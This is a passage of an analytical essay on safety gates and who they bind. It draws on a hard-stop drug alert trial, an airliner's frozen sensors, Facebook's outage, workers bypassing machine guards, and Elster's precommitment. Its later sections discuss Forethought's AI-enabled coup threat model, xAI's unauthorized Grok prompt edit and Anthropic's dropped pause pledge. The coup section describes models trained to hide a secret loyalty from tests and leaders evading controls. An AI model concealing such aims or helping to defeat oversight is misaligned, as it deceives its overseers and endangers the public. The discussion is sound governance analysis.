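These cases show that trusted people can do serious harm, and that a limit suited to the mistake would have prevented some of it. They can't show how often operators make harmful errors, because that would require a count of harmful commands and a count of all commands. The FCA, for example, does not say how many baskets the London desk entered correctly between 2013 and 2022.

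Incidents also become public for reasons unrelated to how common they are. Regulators fined Citigroup because a mistake reached the market. If the New York limit had stopped ten equally bad baskets, the public would probably never have heard of them. Cases that involve AI attract reporters, while an engineer who deletes the wrong table without AI may appear only in a company's internal records. Amazon says it reviews incidents internally whether or not they affect customers. Counts from such reviews would be much more useful than another public report of a disaster.

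Google's 13% estimate for Zero Touch Prod is the nearest thing to a rate in the evidence so far. It measures a share of outages, not how often an engineer's command causes one. It also dates from before AI agents ran commands on live systems, and Google was judging its own project.

There is slightly more evidence on whether people make fewer mistakes than AI. Nolan cites a December 2025 report by CodeRabbit, a code review company, that examined 470 sets of proposed changes to open-source software. It found about 1.7 times as many problems in code written by AI as in code written by people. That figure is for code awaiting review, and it may not apply to commands typed on a live system. Even if it does, people would still make about 60% as many mistakes as agents, which would be a weak reason to exempt them.

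An invented example shows how much the base rate can matter. Suppose the retailer's administrators issue 20,000 commands a year. The gate blocks 90% of harmful commands but also 1% of harmless ones, and each needless block wastes $50 of somebody's time.

| | One harmful command in 10,000 | One harmful command in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands that the gate blocks each year | 1.8 | 0.018 |
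| Harmless commands that it blocks each year | about 200 | about 200 |
| Yearly cost of needless blocks | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Harm per command at which the gate pays for itself | about $5,600 | about $556,000 |

At the higher rate, the gate is worth having if a typical harmful command costs more than $5,600, and a damaged customer table could easily cost that much. At the lower rate, only a disaster would justify it. Even at the higher rate, more than 99% of the blocks are mistaken, so the administrators will find the gate irritating and may look for ways around it.

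The base rate matters much less for a limit set far above normal work. Suppose the New York limit would have saved Citigroup the $48m it lost, and each legitimate basket it blocked cost $1,000 in delay. The limit would then break even after blocking 48,000 legitimate baskets, or 960 a year if such a mistake happened only once in 50 years. A desk that normally trades tens of millions at a time would hardly ever reach $4bn.

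A company can therefore justify hard limits on extreme actions without knowing how often its operators make mistakes. For gates that interrupt everyday commands, it needs its own figures on mistakes. It could collect them by recording every block and override and having someone decide afterwards which commands were mistakes. In January 2022, three months before the $444bn basket, the PRA criticised Citigroup for reviewing its trading controls without using similar records, its history of incidents and near misses, to decide which manual controls most needed automating.

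## What happens when the gate is wrong and the person is right

A gate that interrupts everyday commands will sometimes stop a competent person who is right. She may lose a few minutes, but she may also give up on something urgent or learn to bypass the gate. A randomised trial in two American hospitals measured how people respond when software blocks their orders.

### A drug alert that an ethics board switched off

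Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who prescribed both, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. Strom and Schinnar's team tested a stricter method in a trial published in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010 and summarised in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011).

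In August 2006 the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to two groups. In the first group, the prescribing software blocked any order that would combine the drugs. In the second, the pharmacists' phone calls continued.

A clinician whose warfarin order was refused could stop the antibiotic, and the order would then go through. If the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, the clinician could phone the pharmacy. The clinician could also get past the alert without phoning, by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers therefore called the alert a "nearly" hard stop.

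*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action or requires a third party to override it. The Philadelphia alert was mostly of the second kind, with the pharmacist as the third party, so the trial is closer to a test of overrides that require a third party than to a test of a gate that nobody can pass.

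| | Refusal by software | Phone calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who triggered an alert, or would have | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have caused one | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians who were refused were 88% less likely to reorder, but it was the odds of reordering that fell by 88%. The share of orders that clinicians repeated fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. Compliance was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

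The researchers looked for harm every month and identified four patients in the first group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The hospital's ethics board nevertheless stopped the trial after six months, about a month early. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the second group was ethical.

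Treatment was delayed for four of the 52 patients, or nearly 8%. If the first group of clinicians had complied only as often as the second, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded instead of 111. Whether 85 more successful alerts justify four delayed treatments depends on how many patients would have bled, and Strom and Schinnar say that answering this would require a further review of the records of patients who received both drugs. The trial measured whether clinicians obeyed the alert, not whether the alert was right.

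The delays occurred even though a clinician could phone a pharmacist and explain. Perhaps some clinicians forgot to come back to an order after the refusal. In the decision model for second-person overrides, the share of justified requests that go ahead depended on the approver. It also depends on whether the blocked person asks.

Other medical evidence is more favourable to alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those examining patients' health also reported a benefit there. It mentions as exceptions the Philadelphia delays and a rise in surgical infections after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. According to TechTarget, Powers and colleagues believe that hard stops have an important role but warn that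 a lack of user testing makes unintended consequences more likely. One study in their review suggested that staff accepted the hard stops because they were rare.

### Two frozen sensors outvote the third

On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, gives a preliminary account of the flight. The aircraft had three vanes to measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls. To prevent that, the flight computers push the nose down once the angle passes a limit, and the pilots can't command a larger angle than the computers allow.

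About eight minutes after take-off, in air at −35°C, the first two vanes froze at nearly the same reading, around 4.5°. This had no effect at first, but the limit falls as the aircraft speeds up, and by 08:03 it was down to 4.2°, below the frozen reading. The co-pilot noticed something odd in the speed display and disengaged the autopilot, and the protection took over. The nose dropped below the horizon even though he pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back. By the time the commander took the controls, the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute. He pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet lower.

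The computers did check for faulty vanes, by calculating the mean of the three readings and rejecting any reading that differed from it by more than a set amount. Suppose two vanes give the same wrong reading *w* and the third gives the correct reading *r*. The mean is (2*w* + *r*)/3, so each wrong reading differs from it by |*w* − *r*|/3 and the correct one differs by 2|*w* − *r*|/3. The correct reading is twice as far from the mean, so it reaches the threshold first. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the third vane. Agreement between vanes indicates accuracy only if they are unlikely to fail in the same way, and these vanes were flying through the same cold air.

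The aircraft stayed level only while the commander held the stick more than halfway back. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook, so they reset two computers, without effect, and messaged the airline's technicians. An onboard message indicated a fault in the third vane, so the technicians suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew tried this, but it changed nothing, and they switched the unit back on. The technicians then looked at the readings and suspected that the first two vanes had frozen. At 08:59, about 54 minutes after levelling off, the crew switched off the second unit on the technicians' advice. The computers had already rejected the third unit, so they could no longer run the protection and changed to a simpler mode without it. The autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely at 09:49.

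The designers had designed the protection to give way to the pilots when the computers lacked usable data, but it did not do so for almost an hour because the computers had not detected that the data was bad. A software gate that fails closed has the same limitation, since its designers can only prescribe how it responds to faults it detects. If the retailer's hourly count of deletions sticks at 499, one below the limit, the gate may refuse almost every deletion all night while its status page shows it working normally.

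The commander had full legal authority to depart from the rules in an emergency, and the cockpit had switches that could disable the protection, but the crew did not know which switch to use. In December 2014 Airbus sent airlines a procedure for switching off two of the three units, and warned that in such a case even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. Europe's aviation safety agency made the procedure mandatory the next day.

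Giving the crew more authority would not always help. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 stalled during low-speed checks and crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, French investigators found that the crew did not know ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors, and also cited the crew's lack of training for such flights.

### Wrong, strong and silent

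Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, give a general account of accidents like the one near Bilbao. Automation follows a model of the world, and its actions can be right for that model even when the model doesn't match the world. Dekker and Woods call such a system *strong* if it has the authority to take control from people, and *silent* if people can't easily see what it is doing or will do next. The system may also be difficult for people to redirect.

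Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A control function called MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor was wrong. Before the first crash, pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Afterwards, the recommended procedure was to switch off the electric trim, which MCAS acted through, and turn a wheel by hand. In the second crash, the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the wheel. Their only other option was to switch the electric trim back on, which reactivated MCAS.

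The retailer's administrator would face a similar choice if lifting the halt also restarted the 40 agents.

Woods (2025) extends the argument to AI agents, which he expects to misbehave as people delegate more authority to them. That is a reason to have a way to halt them. But if a gate blocks an administrator's command without showing why, she can't tell whether her command or the gate is at fault.

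Dekker and Woods reason mainly from accidents in which the automation was wrong, so their cases can't show how often it fails or whether people would do better without it. They want designers to treat its misbehaviour as a leading risk and to plan how people will notice it and intervene, but they don't ask designers to remove the automation.

### Engineers locked out of their own network

On 4 October 2021 a command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the command was part of routine maintenance and was meant only to assess the capacity of its backbone, the company's private network of fibre-optic cables. Facebook's gate for such commands was an audit tool that checked them for mistakes, but a bug kept the tool from stopping this one.

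Another automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers translate web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. If a name server can't reach the data centres, it stops advertising its location to the internet, because lost contact usually means that its own connection is unhealthy. That rule is sensible when one site has a problem, but the whole backbone was down, so every site lost contact and withdrew. The rest of the internet then couldn't find the name servers, even though they were still working.

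The engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the network, and the loss of the name servers had broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Their out-of-band access, a separate connection for emergencies, was down too. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict security slowed their entry and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that the outage lasted seven hours and that employees were locked out of their offices.

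The first failure was the opposite of the Bilbao problem, because a gate let a bad command through. The engineers who came to repair the network were competent people, and they faced barriers. Several of those barriers worked exactly as intended, but they were designed to stop intruders.

Facebook thinks much better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. It published no figures that would let an outsider check this. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman had nothing to add, so it is also hard to judge how easily better testing would have found the bug.

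Facebook had long run drills in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and that experience helped its engineers bring services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, so restoring everything at once might have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. But the engineers had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, which would have shown them how much of their repair equipment depended on it.

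The same problem could arise at the retailer if, for convenience, it stored staff passwords on the same server as the customer records and each login updated a field there. A halt that refuses all changes would then prevent the administrator from logging in to lift it. Nobody would notice this while the system was running normally.

### How a guard teaches people to defeat it

Factory machines have guards that stop them when someone opens a door or reaches too close. Workers can defeat some of these guards with simple objects, and a European standard for guard switches requires designers to anticipate the use of needles, keys and coins. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, a study for Germany's accident insurers, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) examined how often workers in metalworking plants bypass guards and why.

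Inspecting about 133,000 companies would have been impractical, so the researchers used two questionnaires. The first went to safety specialists, government-style inspectors employed by the insurers, and people attending training courses. Its 940 respondents estimated on average that nearly 37% of protective devices were temporarily or permanently bypassed. The plants' own safety specialists put the figure at just under a third.

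*Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, a German commission on safety standards, states that the study "has shown" that around 37% of devices are defeated. That wording is too strong. The questionnaire, published by DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the accident insurers, asked for percentages "in your opinion", so the figure is an average of informed impressions rather than a count of devices.

Inspectors filled in the second questionnaire whenever they found a bypassed device or an employee pointed one out, and they completed 202. Because every case involved a known bypass, these responses can help explain the practice but can't show how common it is. According to the full German text, available from DGUV, obvious bypasses may also be overrepresented compared with changes made in software. A company looking for ways round a software gate would have the same difficulty finding the less obvious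 ones.

In the first questionnaire, 43% of the reasons respondents gave were about time, including faster work, pressure to perform and higher output. Respondents also estimated that bypassed devices caused nearly a quarter of machine accidents.

A later online survey, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety specialists. They estimated that people bypass guards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. The earlier survey asked about devices instead of machines and covered only metalworking, so these estimates don't prove that bypassing has declined since 2006. However, 57.3% of respondents reported less bypassing than ten years before, while 18.5% reported more.

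When respondents to the later survey were asked which tasks lead people to bypass a guard, 63.3% chose finding and clearing faults, 52.1% chose setting up and adjusting, and 51.1% chose repair (they could choose more than one). In all of these tasks, a worker often has to watch the machine move from close by, which the guard prevents. If the manufacturer has provided no safe way to do this, the worker has a good reason to defeat the guard. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, written with the accident insurers, Hofmann (2022) writes that people experience a guard as harassment when it doesn't suit the way they have to operate the machine.

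Bypassing the gate then comes to seem harmless. In the earlier example of the retailer's gate, where one command in 10,000 is harmful, an administrator who bypasses a block has less than a 1% chance of causing harm. After 50 bypasses, there is still about a 64% chance that none of them caused harm. She has saved time with each one and may reasonably conclude that the gate is useless, even though the next command it blocks could be harmful.

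A bypass may also outlast the job that prompted it. DGUV considers permanently bypassed machines especially dangerous because they can injure people who don't know about the change. Similarly, if an administrator leaves a script that avoids the gate on a shared server, a colleague or an AI agent may later run it without realising that it skips the usual checks.

Managers' attitudes probably matter too. In companies where a manager had known about at least one bypass, respondents estimated that people bypassed guards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% where managers did not tolerate it. They reported accidents from bypassing in 36.8% of the first group of companies and 17.9% of the second. Badly designed machines could explain part of this difference, since they would encourage workers to bypass guards and managers to ignore it.

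Unlike the factory workers, the Philadelphia clinicians rarely used the workaround available to them. Any of them could have got past the alert by claiming that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent pneumonia, but they overrode only seven alerts that way. Most didn't need to lie, because they could phone a pharmacist. But the trial lasted only six months, and compliance was already falling, so it can't show whether clinicians would eventually have used the pneumonia reason as routinely as Citigroup's trader dismissed warnings.

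### What a block needs if it may be wrong

Suppose the retailer's gate wrongly refuses the administrator's repair script. The refusal message should give the rule, the reading that triggered it and the time of that reading. If the gate refuses because its counter shows 499 deletions, she can count the missing records in the database herself to check whether the counter is stuck. Her count has to come from a different source, since two programs that read the same faulty counter will agree. If two sources disagree with a third, the Bilbao flight is a reason to alert a person before discarding the third reading.

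She should then be able to switch off the faulty check without losing the others. When the Lufthansa crew disabled one protection, their aircraft kept some of the others. At the retailer, disabling the hourly limit should leave the log running, the minimum size of the customer table in force, and the agents halted. These switches need written instructions that she has practised with, and under the third position a colleague would have to agree before she used a switch.

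The Philadelphia delays suggest that a refused command should stay on the screen. The gate could keep it open under the operator's name and page an approver itself, then page the next one if nobody answers within ten minutes. The operator could withdraw the command if she decides it was a mistake. This wouldn't make approvers more careful, but fewer justified commands would be lost because someone was busy or didn't want to wake a colleague.

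KAN argues for giving more weight to what users need, to reduce their incentive to defeat a guard. Fault-finding and repair need their own safe mode on a database, as they do on a factory machine. During a halt, this mode could let an administrator read every record, test scripts on a copy and restore missing records into a separate table. She would have little reason to look for a way round the gate if the permitted way was also the quickest.

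All of this depends on her being able to log in. The repair route therefore needs its own accounts, network connection and copy of the instructions, none of which should rely on the halted system or the gate. If the company directory might be down, the colleagues' phone numbers should be kept somewhere else. To find out whether the route is independent, the company has to shut down the main system in a drill and try to repair it.

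A separate route also gives intruders another way in. Facebook had made such routes hard to use, which is partly why its engineers were slow to recover. The retailer can keep the risk small by limiting the route to restoring records and lifting the halt, and by alerting several people whenever someone uses it. The retailer still has to decide how many minutes of delay it will accept in exchange for stronger security, and measuring recovery time in a drill makes that decision easier.

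A company with enough administrators to form two groups could also test a new block the way the Philadelphia researchers did. The block has to apply to only one group, and someone has to follow up every refused command, because a trial run that only records what the gate would have blocked can't show how many people would have abandoned a justified command after a refusal. The company should decide beforehand how much harm would make it switch the block off, because people who are confident in a safety measure may not think to look for the damage it does.

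## Whether a gate can bind the leaders who own it

The gates described so far can bind the retailer's administrator because the people above her want them to. If the owner of the business rings at 02:30 and tells her to switch the gate off, she can refuse, but he can dismiss her and hire someone who will do it. Requiring a colleague's approval doesn't change much, since he employs the colleague too. The chief executive of a company that builds AI models may have the same power over the rules and the people who enforce them. Political theorists have long discussed how rulers might bind themselves, often using the story of Ulysses and the Sirens.

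### Ulysses and the ropes

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast. When he hears the song, he orders them to untie him, but they don't. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain *precommitment*, or self-binding, in which someone who expects to choose badly later acts now to make that less likely.

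Elster did not count a firm resolution, such as a smoker's promise to himself to smoke less, as precommitment, because the resolve may be gone when the moment comes. Precommitment has to set off some process in the outside world, as when the smoker goes for a long walk in the mountains without cigarettes. This implies that a gate binds its owner only if he can't undo it later, so an owner who keeps the password that disables it has only made a resolution.

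A gate can be more or less out of its owner's reach. *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of Elster's later book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), describes people who remove an option altogether, attach a penalty to it, or make it available only after a delay. The retailer's owner could do any of these. He could have the hosting provider disable permanent deletion, or agree with the provider that it will wait three days before changing the gate at his request. He could also promise his customers in public that nobody can erase their records alone, which would make it embarrassing to go back on the rule. Elster's 1979 book treats telling your friends that you are giving up smoking as the same kind of binding as this promise, since you can still smoke but will hear sarcastic comments if you do.

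Some bindings depend on another person's judgement. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend and so relies on what the friend decides at midnight. If the drinker's child falls ill and nobody else can drive, the friend can reconsider. Tying someone up with a rope allows no such exception, but it also removes the risk that he will talk his way free.

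*Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza's argument that a king's ministers obey him completely when they refuse an order that breaks the state's fundamental laws, just as Ulysses' crew obeyed him by leaving him tied up. By this reasoning, an administrator who refuses to switch off the gate at 02:30 is carrying out the owner's earlier and more considered order. But her position is weaker than the crew's because the owner can replace her, which Ulysses couldn't do to his crew while he was tied to the mast.

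### Wax in other people's ears

Many writers have treated a constitution as a way for a nation to bind itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Elster came close to that view in 1979 and later withdrew from it. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, credits his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, with the remark that political actors only ever try to bind other people. Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding. He adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears.

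A company rule can easily take the same form. Executives may require staff to get a second person's approval before changing a live system, but never settle whether they need it themselves. To find out whom such a rule binds, it helps to ask whether the executives could change the system alone, and whether they could amend the rule alone.

Seip's remark is more of a problem for a theory of constitutions than for a gate. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis from York University in Canada, argues that people often can't control whether they are committed. A chief executive who inherits a gate from a predecessor, or has to accept one from the board, never chose it, but it still blocks the command.

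Elster's second doubt, which is more serious here, is that a constitution may fail to bind anyone, because a society has almost nothing outside itself that could make it keep its commitments. A company does have outsiders, such as customers, lenders and suppliers, and some of them could hold a key.

### The executive who can ask for access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes the most detailed case for controls that bind the head of an AI company. It concerns future AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber attack. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

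The report describes how this might happen inside a company. A chief executive replaces most of the engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions, including instructions to lift restraints on him. He tells those systems to give the next generation a *secret loyalty*, an aim of serving him that the model conceals during tests. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, and eventually an army buys a system that has it.

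A junior employee who wanted to do this would have to steal access. A senior executive may already have the permissions, or can demand them for ordinary reasons such as security or productivity. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders. It is particularly concerned with *guardrail-free models*, versions without the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

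The middle column below gives the purpose of each proposed measure. The last column is an assessment of how a determined leader might respond.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What a leader might still try |
|---|---|---|
| Log and monitor all use of guardrail-free models | Using one unnoticed | Decide who reads the log |
| Require permission from several people to use one | Using one alone | Appoint approvers who depend on him |
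| Avoid training such models at all | Using one in any way | Order staff to train one |
| Give separate teams control of different stages of development | Adding a secret loyalty without help | Merge the teams |
| Have several people review the code used in development | Hiding a secret loyalty in the code | Choose the reviewers |
| Save a fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places | Altering the model later | Add the loyalty before anyone takes the fingerprint |

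The fingerprint in the last row is a hash, like those in the retailer's log. It is computed from the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A matching fingerprint proves that the model hasn't changed, but not that it was sound to begin with, so Forethought also wants independent auditors to look for hidden aims in the model, its training data and its training code.

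Ordinary research also leaves a gap, because technical staff often *fine-tune* models (train them a little further for a particular purpose), and any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules. Forethought says this problem needs more research. Requiring several approvals for fine-tuning would close much of the gap but slow a large part of researchers' daily work.

The AI systems themselves might constrain the leaders. The report recommends training them to refuse to help anyone evade the company's security or insert a secret loyalty, and configuring them to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. This would restore some of the resistance that disappears when AI replaces human staff. It works only while the leader can't retrain the systems, so it depends on the other measures.

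### If the leader can remove the controls

Forethought concedes that many of its security measures could reduce productivity or create legal risk. It also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power, but it has several replies to this point.

Some measures need other people's agreement to remove. A government can't by itself change the terms on which it buys AI from a company, and a leader who takes decision-making power away from colleagues gives them a reason to resist. This reply best fits Elster's requirement, because no one person can remove the control alone. It doesn't cover an internal rule that the chief executive can rewrite.

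A second reply is that a leader will find it hard to justify removing a control that takes up very little of the researchers' time. If it takes up a lot of their time, he can use that as a respectable excuse to remove it. So a company that wants its gate to last has reason to make it quick, even if that means checking fewer actions.

The report also predicts that many people will be opportunists, who would take power only if it were within easy reach. A control could stop them even if a determined person could remove it. The argument is plausible for someone who happens to have a guardrail-free model on his laptop, but it rests on a guess about how many would-be usurpers are opportunists, and the rare determined usurper might do the most damage.

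Finally, nobody knows today who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have an interest in preventing anyone from doing it. That interest weakens as it becomes clearer who could. The head of a company with a long lead over its rivals can reasonably guess that they would benefit from having no controls. If this argument is right, it is a reason to set up the controls early, while most leaders still expect to be on the losing side.

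These replies make it reasonable to expect that the controls reduce risk somewhat, but none includes a measurement of how much.

Binding a leader could also prevent him from acting in an emergency, though the proposals leave room for such action. In an appendix on military AI, the report suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders that several people have approved, but should also have a remote off-switch controlled by humans. A company could likewise let any senior person halt a model at once, but require several people to agree before anyone uses a version without guardrails.

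### What companies say about their own staff

AI companies usually use their most advanced models internally before they release them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each company adopt an *internal usage policy* that determines who may use the most advanced internal systems and under what conditions, with tiers of access based on need and possibly on security clearance. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise these decisions and enforce the policy through technical monitoring and human review. Whether the policy binds the chief executive depends largely on who appoints the board and whether the board can refuse the chief executive's requests.

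Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, ask for evidence that outsiders could check. Their guide sets out what a company should tell regulators about the danger from its own employees and contractors:

- roughly how many people can use an internal model, fine-tune it, or reach its weights
- how many have access to versions with reduced safety filters
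- whether the company logs every interaction and looks for unusual patterns
- whether sensitive operations need several people's authorization

Delaney and colleagues would have companies file most of this confidentially, because a description of the defences could help a malicious insider. But the public would then have to trust the regulator to notice a weak answer. They accept that reporting can't replace technical safeguards, and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive.

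Companies have made only modest claims so far. According to the same guide, OpenAI's safety framework sets the aim of making safeguards robust to malicious actors inside the company as well as outside it. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In its risk report of February 2026, it wrote that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for ASL-3, the level it had activated in May 2025. Defending against them would take more investment in security than the company had made.

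Anthropic's own staff disagreed about what the standard required. Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest rewrite of the company's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some colleagues thought the goal was to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorized access from stealing the weights. Others thought the goal was lower. Karnofsky, writing for himself, considers the higher goal unrealistic in the time the company had.

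Two-party control of the weights would prevent anyone from copying or changing them without a second person's agreement. It would help protect against a lone thief, including an employee with full access. It would constrain a chief executive only to the extent that the second person is free to refuse, and an engineer who reports to the chief executive may have little freedom to do so.

Anthropic (2026) aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work, and plans to have AI analyse them for concerning behaviour by insiders, human or AI. This could cover senior staff too. It is a version of binding (d), the rule that nobody can act without being logged or edit the log. If Anthropic's leaders control both the records and the AI that reads them, the system will be better at catching employees than leaders. Giving a copy of the records to the board or an outside auditor would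 narrow that gap.

Kill switch designers face the same difficulty. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) admit that their halt for AI agents doesn't prevent misuse by whoever holds the operator's key.

### Who changed Grok's instructions?

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it has a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. Someone who can edit the prompt can change millions of answers without retraining the model.

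In February 2025, an edit to Grok's prompt made it briefly censor certain sources (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*). At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the prompt again, and Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the edit was unauthorized and violated its policies, and reversed it.

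The company already had a gate for such changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its statement that the review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident", so there must have been a way to change the live prompt without passing the review. A database has the same weakness if it accepts commands that bypass its gate.

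xAI promised measures to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. It also set about publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and said it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July 2025, members of Congress were still asking what had come of the first promise. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asks which checks and measures the company had actually put in place.

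Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out that xAI didn't disclose who made the May change, so outsiders can't tell whether the person who got past the review was a junior engineer or somebody senior enough to ignore it. A technical barrier that made the review impossible to bypass would stop a junior engineer, but it would stop a senior manager only if the manager couldn't order a subordinate to approve the change or remove the barrier.

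The promised rule applies to "xAI employees". If the chief executive wanted a change, a reviewer who works for him would have to decide whether to refuse it. It isn't obvious that anyone at the company would call the change unauthorized, since the people at the top are usually the ones who give permission.

Publication helps more in that case, because it lets outsiders see an authorized change that they consider wrong. But readers on GitHub can't confirm that Grok is running the prompt xAI publishes there. The May edit changed the live prompt outside the normal process, and a similar edit might never appear on GitHub. Users would then have to infer the change from Grok's answers, much as they did in May.

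### A pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. The commitment that attracted the most attention, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that Anthropic would temporarily pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

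Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Firstpost relays a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company's own announcement gives a longer explanation:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
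- Governments had acted slowly, and US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards planned for more capable models. A report from the RAND Corporation described the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic writes that it could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It chose instead to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts will review the report and publish their conclusions.

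Karnofsky expected some readers to be upset about the loss of a policy that seemed to involve "binding ourselves to the mast", and he holds Anthropic responsible for giving that impression. He points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He thinks a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing only if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well enough, and that otherwise it makes it harder to do the right thing. He suspects that the old policy drew effort towards a few measures for protecting model weights and away from many small improvements in general security.

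Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes the revision, describing Anthropic as "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant yet.

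By Elster's standard, the pledge never bound the company's leaders, because they could withdraw it themselves, and they did so before it had forced them to pause. According to Karnofsky, the leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without slowing development drastically. So they withdrew the pledge when they could see how much keeping it would slow them down.

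The policy still seems to have affected what Anthropic did. Both the company and Karnofsky credit the policy with stronger defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with dangerous weapons. Karnofsky doubts the company would have built them to the same standard without something very similar. They are judging their own work, but the claim is believable, since the policy gave many departments a common goal and failure would have been embarrassing. The risk of embarrassment was apparently enough to get classifiers built, but not enough to make the company accept a long pause while its competitors carried on.

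Karnofsky's argument resembles the case for giving an operator the last word. But it applies much more strongly to a pledge to pause when a model reaches a certain capability than to a rule that two people must review any change to a system prompt. The pledge depends on predictions about technology, rivals and governments several years ahead, while the review rule depends on hardly any predictions and will probably make as much sense in five years as it does now. The failure of the pause pledge is therefore weak evidence against binding leaders to a procedure.

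### Three days' notice for the owner

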